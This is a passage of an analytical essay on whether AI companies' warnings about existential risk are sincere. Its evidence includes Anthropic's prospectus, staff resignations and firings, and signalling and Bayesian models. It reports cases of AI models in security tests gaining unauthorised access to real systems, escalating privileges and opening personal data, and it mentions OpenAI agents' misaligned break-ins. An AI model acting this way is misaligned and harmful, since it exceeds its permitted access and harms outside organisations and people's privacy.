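A company selling shares has to address investors, who would much rather hear good news. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US securities regulator on 1 June 2026 and announced the filing that day (Anthropic, 2026). Two days after Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how the company's lawyers would phrase the end of civilisation as a risk factor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) gave part of the answer by late September, and the full prospectus was made public on 26 October.

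Anthropic writes in its prospectus that "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others in the industry that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. It adds that this applies particularly if people misuse the AI or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints the sentence in full. Anthropic accurately reports that some people believe this, but does not write that it believes it itself.

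In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that existential risk appears in the prospectus "briefly only in the passive voice". He writes that Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He judges that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A comparison with Amodei's public statements mostly supports him.

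| Subject | Amodei to the public | Anthropic to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | Some people, including staff, have raised concerns |
| Agents acting on their own | A swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| AI that improves AI | A main reason to slow down, and a subject for legal limits | The core of the business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it |
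| Pacing | Outside evaluators at once, the rest together with other companies | The same |

The estimate in the first row comes from *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In the first two rows, the prospectus is vaguer than Amodei’s statements but does not contradict them. In the last row, it matches his September essay.

The third row shows the most serious discrepancy. Six weeks after Amodei warned of recursive self-improvement, his company told investors, by Mowshowitz's reading, that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved this. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while boasting to investors that self-improvement was their "competitive advantage". The two statements are compatible, because someone can believe that a race is dangerous, that he will lose it if he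 slows down alone, and that everyone should therefore slow down together. But voters heard mainly about the danger and investors mainly about the need to win, as they would from a tactical speaker.

According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company acknowledged to investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities could then advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures. It also admitted that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterwards, in a passage that *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes with some mockery.

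Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It lists local opposition to data centres as another risk, and says its fight with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" even if it wins in court. These passages fit badly with the idea that Anthropic thinks alarm is simply good for business, because it was telling investors that a frightened public could cost them money.

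Anthropic emphasized hope when it pitched itself to investors. In its video for them, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" in which humanity solves problems that have defeated it for millennia, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that the company must manage the risks carefully. If executives thought that talk of extinction raised the share price, one would expect them to feature it in the video, but most of that talk was in the fine print.

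The sale went ahead on 19 November, at a price above the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic had planned. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the sale price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Direct Message News reports that the prospectus still included the sentence about existential risk. At the ceremony that opened trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. That sounded like a promise to slow down even if other companies did not, which is more than Anthropic had offered in its October filing.

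### Why risk factors are weak evidence of belief

The State of AI, a small news site, argues that the prospectus deserves more trust than Anthropic's earlier warnings. For years the company could talk about existential risk with little consequence and benefit from seeming responsible, whereas it is legally liable for what it tells share buyers. That is true, but the liability is mostly for failing to disclose risks.

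Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement misstated something important or left out something it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The regulator's rules also require companies to describe the material factors that make the investment risky.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI disaster that would halve the value of Anthropic's shares. Buyers paid $81.3 billion, so they would lose about $41 billion, and Anthropic might have to compensate them if it hadn't warned them. Leaving out the warning therefore has an expected cost of about $41 million, while including it costs almost nothing. Anthropic's lawyers would want the warning even if every executive thought the danger was absurd. But it protects the company only against disasters that leave someone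 to sue, so the law gives the lawyers no reason to mention extinction itself.

By October, Anthropic also had little choice but to mention extinction in its prospectus, because leaving it out after Evan Hubinger had posted his estimate on X would have risked a lawsuit. The sentence about concerns "within our organization" therefore partly repeats the September warnings and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

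The length of the warnings is no better as evidence. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69.8 thousand words, against 15.6 thousand for Meta, which went public in 2012 as Facebook. But Quantinuum came second with 50.4 thousand, and it makes quantum computers, which aren't generally seen as a threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). Most of Anthropic's risk factors also concern harm to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public.

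Yet companies don't list every risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 also acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company mentioned racing to build AI at the expense of safety, a risk that Anthropic does discuss.

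The comparison isn't quite fair, because an annual report carries less legal risk than a prospectus, and the researchers collected most of the documents in early 2026, before the September alarm. They also left out Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet listed. SpaceX is a closer match because it has competed with Anthropic since absorbing xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026. Ortutay reports that SpaceX's risk factors filled 38 of more than 250 pages, compared with 93 of 335 for Anthropic, and Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. So fear of lawsuits explains why Anthropic included a warning, but probably not why it wrote so much more about catastrophe than a rival whose owner has warned about AI since 2014. Either Anthropic's leaders are more worried, or they had already said so much in public that their lawyers had to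 include similar warnings in the filing.

The most informative parts of the prospectus describe things that have already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a case against Alphabet for presenting a security failure as a mere possibility after the company had discovered one. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it describes a known incident as something that could happen, and it has no legal reason to invent one. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Investors could also use that statement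 against the company in court if it turned out to be false.

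## Warnings that cost the person who gives them

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus protect the company from lawsuits, so they reveal little about what its leaders believe. A warning is more convincing when the speaker loses something by giving it. In arguing that people who warn about AI are sincere, Alexander cites such losses, including the shares that Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon risked when they left OpenAI and Anthropic. But people also give up money for fame or a better job, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much the speakers stood to lose and what they could expect in return.

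### When a sacrifice is evidence of belief

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify able applicants when they can't observe ability. In his simplest example, an able worker is worth 2 units of pay to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Each year of study costs a less able person 1 unit in money and effort, but costs an able person only half a unit. Suppose employers pay 2 units to anyone who has studied for a year and a half and 1 unit to everyone else. A less able person would have to spend 1.5 units to gain 1, so they don't study. An able person spends only 0.75 to gain 1, so they do. The diploma then identifies able people even if the course taught them nothing. If employers asked for only half a year, everyone would study and the diploma would no longer distinguish able people from the rest.

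A diploma of this kind is a costly signal, and a sacrifice that accompanies a warning can be one too. The sacrifice separates believers from pretenders only if it is greater than what a pretender would gain, but no greater than what the warning is worth to a believer.

Suppose an employee gives up $2 million of shares to speak out. If the resulting fame is worth $300,000 to someone who is only pretending to be concerned, a pretender would lose $1.7 million by doing the same, so the sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity. If speaking out also leads to a book and a new job, and together these benefits are worth $3 million, a pretender would gain $1 million, so the sacrifice is not evidence of sincerity.

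How strongly a warning suggests sincerity depends on how much the speaker expected to lose by giving it. An employee who thought there was only a 10% chance of losing $2 million in shares expected to lose $200,000 on average, and someone who didn't believe their own warning might accept that for fame they valued at $300,000.

The sacrifice may also feel smaller to someone who believes the warning, just as studying is easier for the abler workers in Spence's model. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has little reason to hold shares for twenty. But someone who merely thinks the company is overvalued would also give up its shares readily.

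### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 and resigned in 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox in May 2024, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report. Some employees had seven days to sign, and OpenAI told one of them that refusing "could impact your equity", according to Business Insider.

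Kokotajlo refused to sign. His shares were worth about $2 million, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), and he estimated on the web forum LessWrong that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. On those figures, losing them would have left the family with about $350,000 at most. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, though the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

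Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end. After Vox published the terms, Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back vested shares, meaning shares an employee has already earned, and never would. Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his. But when he refused, he seems to have expected to lose close to the full $2 million, because he wrote on LessWrong about "the equity I gave up".

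A sceptic can point to what he gained. That September, TIME named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI, and he now leads the AI Futures Project. His refusal may also have helped him professionally. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that signing such an agreement should probably disqualify people from leading positions in AI safety. If employers in the field agreed, signing would have damaged the career he wanted, so his net loss from refusing was less than $2 million.

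He is unlikely to have given up most of his family's money to become famous, since he wrote at the time that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". His refusal is the best evidence of sincerity among the individual cases.

The discussion began when a user called simeon_c proposed that funders of AI safety work repay some of Kokotajlo's loss to encourage others to refuse. This would probably produce more warnings, but each would be weaker evidence, because an employee who leaves expecting donors to refund $1.8 million of a $2 million loss is risking only $200,000.

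Somebody else asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. A person sincerely worried about AI could reasonably have answered yes, so the employees who signed may have been just as worried as he was.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon probably gave up less than Kokotajlo risked. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Alexander writes that Coxon was likely giving up millions of dollars, but nobody has published the value of the shares. Because they were unvested, he would have lost them by quitting even if he had said nothing afterwards. Kokotajlo had already earned his shares and could apparently have secured them by promising to keep quiet.

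But his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, and someone who cared only about money would have waited until after that to resign. Coxon told Mills, correctly, that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which rules out the simplest version of the marketing theory in his case. He does still own shares in OpenAI, where he worked for most of the previous three years, and he has not said what they are worth.

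The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, called the resignation "an op". It pointed out that Coxon left Anthropic soon after joining, and that the Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready. Officers of three campaign groups shared his post on X within 15 minutes, and all three groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The site suggested that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted regulation that would eliminate its competitors. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with anyone.

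An exclusive newspaper story takes some planning, and the campaigners may have known about it in advance, but a sincere person who wanted to be heard would plan too. Anyone who thinks Anthropic was behind the resignation has to explain why Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives. He also wrote that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would hurt the value of his OpenAI shares. And he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which made his story less dramatic.

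Coxon may still have wanted attention. A post that so many people read can lead to a book or a new career. Someone who only pretended to fear AI, and had OpenAI shares to fall back on, might have thought that chance worth giving up a job he had held for four months. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he wasn't trying to raise Anthropic's share price, but weaker evidence of how much he fears AI.

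### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the testing organisation METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

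Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI said the safety researchers it fired had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Citing Bloomberg, she adds that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. On 9 October the company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

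The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had given their own account the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", denied being the source of a press leak, and said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

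Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers and asked what it was hiding. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California law protects employees who raise concerns with the government or inside the company, but not those who take them to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect employees who do that.

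Losing a job is evidence of belief only if the person saw the risk and went ahead anyway. The three researchers say they thought they were doing normal work, which would mean they didn't knowingly risk their jobs. If OpenAI is right that they broke its rules, they may have knowingly taken that risk for the sake of safety, or they may just have been careless.

A sceptic would say that most companies would dismiss an employee for passing details of their infrastructure to outsiders, and that an open letter about safety makes an embarrassing exit look principled to future employers. But the letter is not much of an attack on OpenAI, since its signatories write that they are "immensely proud" to have been part of the team.

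The dismissals probably matter more for the people who stayed. An OpenAI employee considering taking a concern to METR without permission now has to expect dismissal, with little legal protection. Fewer employees will do it, and those who do will be easier to believe. Silence from OpenAI's staff is therefore less reassuring than it was. Warning as part of a large group is safer. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A company can't easily dismiss 394 people, and Altman backed a slowdown in September, so each signer risked very little.

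### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The clearest case of a company losing business over its principles is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026 President Trump announced that the whole federal government would stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can stop contractors from using a company's products in their work for the armed forces.

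Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. This was still the status in late October, when Nolan described the dispute.

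The lost contract was worth up to $200 million, which by August Anthropic was taking in as revenue about every 27 hours. The designation was a greater threat, because many large companies also sell to the armed forces. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Pentagon officials had threatened the company with the designation before its final refusal, so it knew roughly what it was risking.

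The dispute also brought Anthropic customers. Within days Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. OpenAI had just signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits, and some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest. About 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in $200 million a year. It isn't clear how many of the people who downloaded Claude paid for it. It also isn't clear how many came because of the dispute, since Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl that month.

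When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it could not have counted on gaining many sympathetic customers, and the president's hostility was a serious risk for a business that needed export rules, power stations and data centres. A sceptic can still call the refusal an investment in the company's reputation, but a company that was only pretending to be concerned would more likely have accepted the terms and issued a statement about responsible use.

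The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money and political favour to keep some of its stated limits. It is much weaker evidence that the company's executives believe AI could cause extinction, because an executive could object to mass surveillance while privately thinking that idea is nonsense.

### Anthropic's revised commitments

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, at some risk to its business, to keep its limits on what customers could do with Claude. In the same month, it loosened a limit on what it could build by dropping its pledge about training more capable models. Keeping that pledge would probably have been more expensive, because Anthropic's whole business depends on releasing better models.

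The revised policy has two columns, according to The Star. One lists what Anthropic itself refuses to do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone. This is more honest than a single list, because readers can see which promises could hurt the company now and which won't affect it until its rivals agree to them.

Amodei's September proposals divide in a similar way. Anthropic offered to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but most of the proposed slowdown depends on other companies and governments. The offer is a good signal in Spence's sense because it burdens an honest company less than a dishonest one. An honest company mainly faces some inconvenience and a risk of leaks, while one that has exaggerated its safety work risks being exposed.

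That reasoning only works if the evaluators can see enough and report what they find. Nolan reports that OpenAI let in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for six days after the Hugging Face break-in, and that critics complained METR had too little time and access. Even a company with a lot to hide could probably keep it hidden for six days. Hiding it would be much harder if evaluators had the continuing, employee-level access that Anthropic promised.

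### The timing of the share sales

In September Altman confirmed that OpenAI had put off its share sale until 2027, Xinhua reported. Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. Neither decision is strong evidence of whether the company was willing to make a sacrifice.

OpenAI had ordinary reasons to delay going public. Its agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems, and a prospectus would have had to describe the legal risks. The trouble grew after Altman confirmed the delay, and by early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents and received an investigative subpoena from California's attorney general. OpenAI could still raise money privately, so the delay may not have hurt it much.

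At an interest rate of 8%, waiting a year to receive the $81.3 billion it raised would have cost Anthropic about $6.5 billion. Accepting that cost would be a useful sign of sincerity only if a sincere person would think it worthwhile, and someone who shares Amodei's view that careful companies should lead the field would gain nothing by waiting. So we would expect the share sale from him whether or not he is sincere.

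Since the sale, Anthropic has had outside shareholders who can sell their shares or sue if it slows down and loses customers. Its directors have some protection because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh its stated mission alongside profit. Even so, a voluntary slowdown would probably be harder for Anthropic now than before November, which would make it more convincing as a sign of sincere concern.

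### Are conditional promises worth anything?

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a global pause depended on no competitor exploiting it, which, according to The Star, was widely seen as nearly impossible to achieve anytime soon. Anthropic and OpenAI were then each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks. The Stop AI movement calls the companies' commitments empty words, and it has a point, because a company risks little by promising to pause only if all its competitors do too.

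Anthropic argues in its defence that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to others. Suppose four companies are equally close to building a dangerous system, and one stops for six months. One of the other three still builds the system by the same date, and the company that stopped has less money and influence to get anyone to be careful. If that is right, stopping alone would be a pointless sacrifice, and refusing to do it is not a sign of bad faith.

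The defence leaves out the effect each company has on the others. OpenAI hurries partly because Anthropic is close behind or ahead, so it might feel less pressure if Anthropic slowed down. A leading company that stopped and explained why might also persuade lawmakers who now suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch. But OpenAI might just hire Anthropic's staff and take its customers. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because no leading company has tried it.

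Because of this uncertainty, a sincere company and an insincere one can make the same conditional promise and behave identically for years.

| Situation | A company that believes in the danger but thinks a lone halt is useless | A company that only wants to look responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep racing | Keeps racing | Keeps racing |
| Lawyers say a joint slowdown may break antitrust law | Asks the government for permission | Cites the law and does nothing more |
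| Rivals agree to slow down and admit inspectors | Slows down | Finds a new condition |
| Its own new model is ready but outside evaluators have doubts | Accepts a delay it can afford | Releases the model |

Some of these tests are available already. The US Justice Department, for example, issues business review letters telling companies whether it would challenge a proposed plan. Applying costs little more than lawyers' fees, so an application would be weak evidence of sincerity, but a company that kept citing antitrust law without ever applying would look insincere.

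A company could also back its promise with money, for example by depositing $5 billion with an independent trustee and forfeiting it if its named rivals slowed down and it did not. A company that meant to keep its word would lose only the use of the money while it was on deposit. But a company that was bluffing, and thought there was a 1% chance of its rivals slowing down, would expect to forfeit only $50 million on average, a low price for a good reputation. The deposit would therefore be convincing only if a joint slowdown was reasonably likely.

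The best evidence that a company's warnings are sincere would be an action that costs it money before its rivals act, without giving them the lead. For example, it could hold back a finished model for a few weeks because evaluators were not satisfied, while a competitor released a better one. If the new model would add 10% to annual revenue of $65 billion, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million. A company that feared its own models could accept that loss without falling far behind, so it could not refuse on the grounds that slowing down alone would give rivals the lead. A company that was only pretending would have to decide whether looking responsible was worth $750 million. The evaluators would need to confirm that the model was otherwise ready for release, since a company short of chips could present an unavoidable delay as caution.

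Amodei came close to this on the first day of trading, when he promised to take as long as safety required. The first real test of that promise will come when Anthropic has a model ready, its evaluators have doubts, and OpenAI has just released a better one.

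## How far a speaker's motive should change a reader's belief

Outsiders can rarely be sure why someone is warning about AI. Most warnings require no sacrifice from the speaker, and even a resignation or a lost contract can have more than one explanation. But readers can decide what to believe without knowing the motive. They can use Bayes' rule, a rule of probability, to estimate how much a suspected motive weakens a warning.

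### Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 10% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because there is one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

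Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger from AI is serious. Suppose also that a scientist with nothing to gain would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it is serious and 0.2 if it isn't, since careful people also raise false alarms. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so it raises the odds that the danger is serious from 1:9 to 4.5:9, or 1:2. The reader should now put the chance at 33%.

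Now suppose the warning comes from an executive who profits from alarm. He would also warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is serious, but with probability 0.8 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, the odds become 1 to 8, and the reader's belief rises only to 11%. He may have used the same words as the scientist, but he would probably have said them even if the danger weren't serious.

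The executive's motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but the warning still doesn't lower the reader's belief below the original 10%. It would do so only if he were more likely to warn when the danger is not serious than when it is. A company might behave this way if it kept quiet about real dangers and distracted people with imaginary ones. If it warned with probability 0.5 about serious dangers and 0.8 about trivial ones, its warning would lower the reader's belief to 6.5%. But the reader would need evidence of such a scheme beyond the fact that alarm is profitable. Similarly, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero points out in *Living with Ignorance* that lacking good grounds to trust an expert is not always the same as having good grounds to distrust her.

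Most readers won't be sure which kind of speaker they are hearing. If they think there is a two-in-three chance that the executive is as honest as the scientist, the probability of a false alarm is 0.4, the average of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The ratio is then 2.25, and their belief rises to 20%.

People who disagree about AI executives mostly disagree about the 0.8 figure. It looks too high for the industry as a whole, because the leaders of Microsoft and Amazon have played the danger down. It is more plausible for Anthropic, which has built its reputation on taking the danger seriously and would surprise people if it stopped. Replacing 0.8 with 0.5 would raise belief to 17%.

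### Reassurance, admissions and repeated warnings

The same arithmetic applies to people who profit when the public isn't worried about AI, such as chipmakers. In the table, each speaker either warns or reassures, and the reader always starts with a belief of 10%. The figures are again invented.

| Speaker and statement | Probability if the danger is serious | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
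|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested, warns | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 33% |
| Profits from alarm, warns | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| Disinterested, reassures | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 1% |
| Profits from calm, reassures | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 8% |
| Profits from calm, warns | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 53% |

When Nvidia's Jensen Huang compares AI to a microwave oven, a reader should be only slightly reassured. If he said that AI might kill everyone, that would be far more alarming than hearing it from Amodei. Lawyers call such a statement an admission against interest, and courts sometimes accept one as evidence when they would otherwise exclude second-hand testimony.

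An admission is strong evidence only if the speaker would hardly ever make it falsely. It is often hard to tell whether an AI company's warnings count as admissions, because alarm may attract investors while frightening voters and consumers. If alarm hurts the company more than it helps, its warnings are admissions against interest, and readers should take them more seriously than the scientist's.

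Several warnings can be much stronger evidence than one if the speakers reached their views separately. When a second disinterested scientist warns independently, the reader multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, which raises belief from 33% to 69%. If the second scientist only repeats the first, belief stays at 33%. If she repeats the first half the time and judges for herself otherwise, it rises to 44%. It would take thirteen independent warnings from executives like the one in the example to equal one from a disinterested scientist.

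Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker's followers ever add evidence for what the speaker says. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he says, and concludes that a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general. One reason to agree with Coady is that people can choose carefully whom to follow. If a hundred engineers compared several surveyors' records and all chose to rely on the same surveyor, their choice would be evidence of that surveyor's reliability, even if none of them inspected the roof being surveyed. Geoffrey Hinton's following might likewise be some evidence of his reliability, though weaker evidence about AI itself.

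### When it is fair to bring up a motive

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is an unreliable source for a chemical theory, but other chemists tested the idea and it was right. As Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." An argument from motive commits the genetic fallacy if it concludes that AI is safe because the people who call it dangerous are selling something.

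They also urge readers to study the arguments about AI instead of executives' schemes. This is good advice for people with the time and training to follow it. Everyone else has to rely partly on what other people say, so it matters who those people are.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote several books about fallacies, argued that pointing out a speaker's bias is often legitimate. In one of his examples, a woman says that reports of acid rain are exaggerated and that controlling it would be too expensive, and her opponent replies that she is the president of a coal company. This is a fair reason not to take her argument at face value, especially if she had presented herself as neutral, but it doesn't refute her claims. In Walton's account, evidence of bias gives listeners a reason to ask critical questions, which the speaker can still answer. The attack becomes a fallacy when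 the critic treats it as the end of the discussion.

How much a speaker's motive matters depends on how much of the case relies on trust. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%", which he gave without a calculation, relies almost entirely on trust, while a published mathematical proof hardly relies on it at all. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, argues in terms of probability that once you fully understand an argument, learning who made it tells you very little more. For example, a homeowner who has seen the rotten beams can ignore the roofer's commission.

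A speaker with a stake in the outcome can mislead people using only true facts and sound reasoning, by leaving things out. OpenAI did this when it described GPT-4's success with an online test without mentioning that the model had human help. So even a reader who can follow the argument should consider what the speaker's motive might lead them to leave out.

### What a free statement can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it or immediately check it. A sacrifice can make a warning credible, but cheap talk can also convey information if the speaker and listener want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information it can convey.

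In a simple version of their model, the size of a danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The speaker knows the size and the listener doesn't. The listener wants precautions that match the danger exactly, so a danger of 40 calls for precautions of 40. The speaker wants precautions 10 points higher. If the listener believed whatever number he heard, the speaker would add 10 to the true size. The listener would then start subtracting 10, the speaker would add 20, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

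The speaker can still communicate something by choosing between two vague statements, "the danger is below 30" and "the danger is above 30". The listener responds with precautions at the middle of the stated range, either 15 or 65. A speaker who knows that the danger is 30 wants precautions of 40, which is equally far from both. If the danger is smaller, he prefers 15, and if it is larger, he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie. Any more precise set of statements would give him a reason to exaggerate. Fewer statements can remain honest as the gap grows between the precautions the two people want.

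| How much higher the speaker wants precautions to be | Different statements that can be honest |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, which tells the listener nothing |

According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* course page, a speaker can reveal everything when both people want the same thing, but talk conveys nothing useful when one person's gain is always the other's loss. If their interests partly overlap, a speaker who favours alarm is more precise when he reassures. In the example, danger is rated from 0 to 100, so "below 30" narrows it to a range of 30 points, while "above 30" leaves a range of 70.

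AI executives and their families would die in an extinction too, so their interests are fairly close to the public's on whether the technology could kill everyone. Their interests differ widely from the public's on who should pay for safety testing and whether rivals should be allowed to catch up. Under the model, this suggests that listeners can learn more from what executives say about the danger than from what they say about the remedy. This assumes that executives see extinction as a real possibility. An executive who privately thought the idea was absurd would have only a financial interest.

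The model also assumes that the speaker can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) explains that economists have a separate theory for cases in which people can withhold evidence but not fake it. If a company runs ten safety tests and publishes seven, a listener who knows about the other three should suspect that their results didn't suit the company. When listeners reason like this, the company does better to publish almost everything. But listeners have to know that the unpublished tests exist, and outsiders usually don't know what tests an AI company has run.

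Navin Kartik's own model falls between these theories: speakers can lie but have some reason not to. They tend to exaggerate, and listeners can correct for this as long as people with different evidence make different claims. The correction stops working at the top of the scale, where everyone whose evidence is bad enough makes the strongest possible claim. Warnings about AI have a similar problem, because nobody can predict anything worse than human extinction. A listener can't tell from that prediction alone whether the speaker has seen something slightly worrying or something dreadful.

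### How much sponsorship changes the results of drug studies

These models show that interest can distort what people say, but not how much. The best measurements come from medicine, because drug companies pay for many studies of their own products and other people study the same drugs. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical evidence, published the review.

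| Compared with other studies, how often industry-sponsored studies had | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results showing that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results about harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agreed with their own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

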